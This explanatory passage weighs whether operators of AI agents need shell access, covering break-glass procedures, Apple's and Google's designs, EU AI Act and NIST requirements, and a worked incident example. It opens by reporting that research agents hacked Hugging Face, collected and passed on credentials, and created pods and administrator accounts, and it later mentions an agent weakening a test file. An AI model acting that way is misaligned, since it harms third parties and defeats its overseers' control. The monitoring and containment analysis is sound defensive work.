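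Stopping the agents took more than ending their sessions. On 20 July responders shut down six pods that agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs and blocked the evaluation from restarting. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. Staff then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July.

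In describing this initial response, OpenAI doesn't mention anyone opening a live terminal beside a running agent. Responders may have used terminals to remove accounts or rebuild machines, but OpenAI credits the discovery to monitoring alerts and its exchange with Hugging Face.

The outside investigation doesn't settle the question. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, but their report says the period started on 26 June. In both accounts, the period ends six days before the alert that led OpenAI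 to stop the agents.

A shell in one of the sandboxes would have shown an operator only one agent's files and processes. To find the messages, the operator would have had to know to look on the shared server. Bringing any credentials into the sandbox would also have been risky, because these agents were collecting credentials and passing them on.

OpenAI now relies more on automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning and actions. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the monitor might do worse against something unfamiliar. OpenAI is also building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of work, type of agent or task, so that responders don't have to find and stop each session individually.

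Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An operator could use a live terminal in that time to check a suspicious process or file. If he still isn't sure after 30 minutes, he should stop the agent and then continue his inspection.

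## Whether operators should have shell access at all

An operator can use a shell to check a suspicious process only if the company allows it. With standing access, named operators can open a shell whenever they like. With break-glass access, an operator can open one only in an emergency, for a stated reason and a limited time, and someone reviews the session afterwards. A company can also decide that nobody gets a shell.

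A decision to deny operators shell access is easier to reverse in some systems than in others. On AgentCore, a company can deny everyone permission to run commands, but an administrator can restore it within minutes. A company that builds its own server software can leave out the programs that provide a shell, so nobody can open one on a running server without loading new software onto it.

### The argument from responsibility

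The argument for access has three premises:

1. Operators are responsible for what the agent does.
2. To be responsible for it, they need evidence that doesn't come from the agent, and they need to be able to act on that evidence.
3. A shell gives them both.

The first premise is fair if the company has also given its operators the authority to stop the agent. The second seems right, since Jonas can't vouch for a test result if his only evidence is the agent's report. The third is partly true. A shell shows the current state of one machine, and opening it doesn't stop anything.

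Even if all three are true, they show only that a shell would be enough. Operators need a shell only if nothing less risky would do, and there are four obvious alternatives that might.

Exported logs are records that the system sends to storage outside the runtime as events happen. They are better than a shell at showing past events, such as an agent weakening a test file and then restoring it. If they include a system-level trace, they don't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. But somebody has to choose in advance what to record. In the invoice example, a log could have shown that 48 tests passed but not the time-zone setting that made them pass.

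With a snapshot, an operator can look for things that nobody thought to log. He would have found the time-zone setting in Codex's configuration file this way. He can open the copy on an isolated machine, where he can't disturb the agent. However, a copy of the files doesn't show what a live network connection is doing, and it contains the same private documents as the original.

A stop control lets the operator end a session but gives him no evidence about it. Ending the session can prevent it from doing further harm, but doesn't repair the harm already done. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also had to shut down pods and remove administrator accounts.

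A fixed set of diagnostic commands might list the processes, show which files have changed and print the harness's settings without any secrets. Such a set would have solved the invoice problem if someone had thought to include the settings. The company can improve the set by adding a command after each new kind of failure.

These four cover most of what the second premise requires, but not unanticipated live failures that disappear when someone restarts the machine. Better design can also reduce the need for a shell, as when Anthropic moved its harness out of the container. The argument therefore supports shell access for some failures, and for fewer of them the better the company's other tools are.

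The agent's interface could also provide some of the evidence. Feng and colleagues suggest that it display the sandbox's health, including its age and any sign that the agent's activity has leaked out. Because few developers do this, Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators prioritize it. They also warn that nobody has settled which measurements to use, and that poor ones could make a broken sandbox look healthy.

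### The argument for removing the shell

The case against shell access is that it can bypass safeguards, expose private data and let people make changes that nobody has reviewed.

BeyondTrust's test showed the first of these, because its command never reached the model or the guardrails. Jonas's work on the invoices is an example of the third. If he changed the invoice program through the company's usual process, a colleague would read the change before it went live, but when he edits a file in a shell, the agent may use it seconds later.

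Shell access can expose users' private data even when the operator is honest. A user who uploads a medical certificate so that an agent can fill in a form has a reason to let the agent read it, but probably doesn't know that an operator can read it too. If the operator opens the folder to find out why the form failed, they learn about the illness. This isn't misuse, because reading files is a normal part of debugging. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives a similar example, in which an administrator backing up a server during an outage accidentally copies users' data.

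Better records might show that Jonas opened the certificate, but they wouldn't have stopped him from reading it. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, suggests linking each access to a customer's support case, so that software can check whether the data belongs to that customer. This works well for a tool that fetches one record at a time. In a shell, the company can link the whole session to a case, but it can't easily check each file that Jonas opens.

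The risk also grows with the number of people who have access, so access that seems harmless in a small team can become dangerous in a large company. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, assume that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage among n engineers is then 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 1.4% for a team of 14 and about 75% for 1,400 engineers. The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that the mistakes are independent.

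Removing the shell achieves little if the same people can get equivalent access another way. Jonas could release a new version of the agent that copies every customer's files to him. If he can send messages in a customer's session, he could also ask the agent to print the certificate. Google (2024) addresses the first problem by requiring most production software, including its most critical services, to be built from code that a colleague has reviewed. Jonas's company would have to restrict messages separately.

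### Apple's servers have no shell

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's service for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. One of its five requirements is "no privileged runtime access", which means Apple's staff must have no special way to bypass the privacy protections, even during an outage.

Apple therefore left remote shells and interactive debugging tools off the servers. It also left out general-purpose logging, so only logs and measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a server. The servers run only software that Apple has signed, and nobody can add a debugging tool to a running server.

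This also rules out break-glass access. Apple's reason is that it is "exceptionally difficult to place enforceable limits" on such access once an administrator is using it. Criminals also try to steal administrators' credentials to gain this access.

Apple's design has the advantage over a company policy that outsiders can check it. Apple promised to publish the software for every production server, and a user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running a published version. If Apple added a shell, researchers could find it in the software. A customer of the billing company has no comparable way to check whether Jonas can open a shell.

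The design is harder to apply to agents that work for hours. Apple's original service deletes a user's data once it has returned the response, whereas an agent may need its files until the next day. In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres for tasks that include "agentic tool-use". *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the ban on privileged access still applies there, though Apple planned to add the full set of protections gradually over the summer. It doesn't explain how Apple would debug a long agent session.

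Without a shell, engineers can try to reproduce a failure on a machine that holds no users' data. Apple offers researchers a version of its server software that runs on a Mac and could be used this way. But the invoice fault appeared only when someone ordered late in the evening, so a billing company with no shell might have to ask the customer for the order. If the customer refused, the company could not reproduce the fault.

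### Google approves commands one at a time

Google has kept some shell access, but its Zero Touch Prod rule requires every change to its live systems to be made by automation, checked by software beforehand, or made through an audited break-glass mechanism.

Most of Google's staff have no shell on production machines. They send commands to a safe proxy, a program that checks each command and has it run for them. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a service. Google describes what one such proxy does:

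1. It logs the request and checks that she belongs to a group that may make it.
2. Because the command is risky, it waits for approval from a senior colleague.
3. It runs the command and returns the output.

The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies. Safe commands, such as those that show how busy a machine is, can run without approval.

People who want to keep shells reply that an unexpected failure may need a command nobody planned for. Google accepts this. When its playbooks don't cover a failure, staff can send the proxy any command, even an unlisted one. Unlike in an ordinary shell, the command runs only after another authorised person approves it.

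Approval takes time, though. If a diagnosis needed 40 commands and each approval took a minute, the waiting alone would exceed OpenAI's 30 minutes. A few of Google's teams still have shells for the most complex problems, but someone else has to authorise each use. Google lets a person open a shell alone only when staff are otherwise locked out. It keeps the keys for this emergency access offline, on tamper-resistant hardware, and logs the whole session.

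Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, the company classified a sample of its incident reports and extrapolated from them. The figure covers all of Zero Touch Prod's measures, including automatic limits on how fast a change can spread, so it doesn't show how many outages came from people using shells. It also doesn't show how many outages lasted longer because someone was waiting for approval.

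A company could copy this design on AgentCore by letting only a proxy send one-shot commands. The company would have to write the rules itself because, according to AWS, any caller who passes its permission check has access to the whole microVM session. The approver would also need to read any script that a command runs. Google lists other drawbacks, including the cost of running a proxy, the chance that it fails, and the risk that an attacker takes control of it.

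### Which arrangement suits which agent

The arguments have different weight for different agents. This table gives the best case for each arrangement.

| | Standing access | Break-glass access | No shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's test agent | The developer can experiment freely and learn how the agent works | A test runs undisturbed unless something breaks | Nobody can affect the test by accident |
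| A company's production agent | An operator can start on an outage within seconds | Operators can handle unforeseen failures, with a reason and a review each time | Every repair goes through review and survives the next rebuild |
| An agent with many customers' private data | One operator can rescue thousands of customers' tasks without waiting | Staff see private files only when a failure threatens something worse | Customers don't have to trust the staff, and a thief with a staff password can't open a shell |

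Developers should usually have standing shell access to their test agents, provided that the agents use invented data and a role that can't reach live systems. Google also leaves shells on test machines that don't run production services, and calls them a valuable teaching tool. Developers should stay out of the agent's session during a formal evaluation, because a stray file could affect the score.

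For a production agent, break-glass access is the best default. Standing access saves a few minutes in an emergency, but its risks are constant. Having no shell would be safer if the company could diagnose every problem without one, but few companies can be sure of that when an agent is new. A company that hasn't used its shell for a year could consider removing it.

Operators should have no shell on machines where an agent holds many customers' private data. A company that can't yet manage without one could allow emergency-only ("break-glass") access and ask the affected customer for consent first. It should also isolate customers from each other. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* warns that agents sharing an instance aren't isolated from each other, so an operator who opened a shell there to help one customer might be able to read another's files.

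### What EU law and NIST's controls require

The EU's AI Act has rules on logging and human oversight for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a listed use, such as choosing between job applicants (Annex III), or because it is in a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I). An agent that corrects invoices probably isn't high-risk, but one that screens job applications could be.

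The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. *Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26* now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system the provider and the one that uses it the deployer. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

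| Article | What it requires | How a company could comply without a shell |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Exported logs |
| 14 | People can monitor the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it | Alerts, a way to undo actions, and a stop control |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls, normally for at least six months | Log storage outside the runtime |
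| 26 | The deployer assigns competent overseers, monitors the system, suspends it if it may present a risk, and keeps the logs it controls, normally for at least six months | Trained staff with the authority to switch the agent off |

None of the four articles requires a shell. Article 14 comes closest, since it requires that overseers be able to "intervene in the operation" of a system or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*, wording as of 27 July 2026). The Act leaves providers to decide whether their overseers need a shell to monitor the system properly.

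Shell access alone wouldn't be enough to comply either. Operators would still need automatic logs, and freezing the harness from a shell could leave an upload running, which may not be a safe state. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires overseers to have the necessary training and authority, which shell access doesn't provide.

The AI Act normally doesn't cover an agent that a developer is testing until someone puts it on the market or into use. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that this exclusion doesn't apply to tests in real-world conditions. A developer who tested a hiring agent on real applicants couldn't rely on it.

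The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal agencies that many companies also use. Its control MA-4 covers nonlocal maintenance, or maintenance over a network. It requires organisations to approve and monitor this work, use strong authentication, keep records, and end the session and the connection afterwards. On AgentCore, the shell keeps running after an operator disconnects, so disconnecting wouldn't be enough to end the session.

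Another control, AU-14 (session audit), calls for the ability to record, view or log what a user does in a session, under circumstances the organisation defines and after consulting lawyers. An AgentCore customer would need a terminal recorder for this, since AWS doesn't log what people type in a shell. NIST includes MA-4 in its standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems but leaves AU-14 out of all three, so an organisation has to choose to add it. MA-4 sets conditions for organisations that allow remote maintenance, and AU-14 for those that choose to audit sessions, but neither requires anyone to have a shell.

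### One emergency, from request to review

Suppose the billing company has chosen break-glass access for its production agent, and the agent stops after uploading 1,900 of 9,000 corrected invoices. The transcript ends with an upload command and no result. Diagnostic commands show that the upload process still exists but is idle, and the files look normal. A restart might clear the fault, but it would destroy the evidence of its cause.

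- 21:40: Jonas pauses the agent, which any operator on duty may do without approval.
- 21:42: He requests a shell, giving the incident number, the session ID and what he has already checked.
- 21:48: His colleague Mara approves the request. The access system gives him a role under his own name for 60 minutes.
- 21:50: A program copies the workspace and the process list to restricted storage.
- 21:56: Jonas opens the shell through a recorder, which connects him only to this session.
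- 22:20: He finds that the invoice store has two network addresses and that one doesn't answer from inside this microVM. The network team removes it.
- 22:25: An administrator invalidates the credentials that the agent's role was using, and the company starts a new microVM from the approved image.
- Monday: Two people who weren't involved review the session.

| Step | Risk it reduces | Cost during the failure |
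|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | The agent does more damage or overwrites a repair | Customers' work stops |
| Get approval | One person misuses the access or acts on a bad idea | Minutes of waiting, or more if nobody answers |
| Use a named identity | Nobody can tell which operator entered | Seconds, unless the login service is also down |
| Set a time limit | Someone uses forgotten or stolen access later | Jonas may have to ask again halfway through a repair |
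| Take a snapshot | Jonas's own commands destroy evidence | Several minutes, and another copy of private data to protect |
| Record the session | His commands leave no record | Little, unless the recorder fails and keeps him out |
| Replace the credentials | Someone uses copied keys afterwards | Other agents with the same role may stop briefly |
| Rebuild the runtime | Forgotten processes and edits stay behind | The agent loses its conversation and unfinished work |
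| Review the session | Emergency access becomes routine | None at the time |

Jonas needed 16 minutes to get to his first command. Under OpenAI's rule, he would have had 14 minutes left. Because he paused the agent first, the company mostly lost service during the delay rather than suffering further damage. The pause has to leave the health check running and reporting that the agent is busy, or AgentCore could shut down the microVM before he gets in.

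Approval is useful only if Mara can refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may feel uncomfortable rejecting a manager's request, so they suggest letting approvers refer a case to a security team afterwards. The company also needs a plan for when nobody answers, such as a second approver on call. If the approval system is down, Czapiński and Wolafka suggest contacting the team that runs it, or letting the operator ask to act alone and give a reason. Such a request should probably alert security staff, who would review it. This emergency route must not depend on the approval system, and Barrett and colleagues recommend testing such routes regularly.

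Something must enforce the 60-minute limit, because an open AgentCore connection can outlast the permission used to open it. The recorder can close the connection when the time is up, and the rebuild ends the shell. The recording also misses some activity, because a script can do far more than it prints.

Replacing the credentials is the step people are most likely to skip once the agent is working again. AWS lets an administrator reject all credentials that a role received before a chosen time, so other agents with that role then have to obtain new ones. If Jonas also saw permanent keys in a `.env` file, someone has to replace each one separately.

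Rebuilding fits the way engineers already run containers. Google advises replacing the whole image instead of logging in to change a live container. Teleport, which sells access-control products, recommends in *Secure Agent Environment* that every agent's virtual machine have an expiry time, so some rebuilding would happen anyway. But a rebuild doesn't clean shared storage, so the company should compare the files there with the snapshot. Before the new session continues, it should also check which invoices reached the store, or the agent might upload some twice.

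One reviewer should know the agent well enough to judge whether Jonas's commands made sense. Barrett and colleagues recommend a separate central team to look for break-ins, because an attacker may leave only one or two odd sessions in each department. The reviewers compare the recording with Jonas's request, set a date for deleting the snapshot, and ask why he needed a shell. He needed one because no diagnostic command listed the machine's network connections or tested the store's addresses. The company adds one, so the next operator who encounters this fault won't need a shell.
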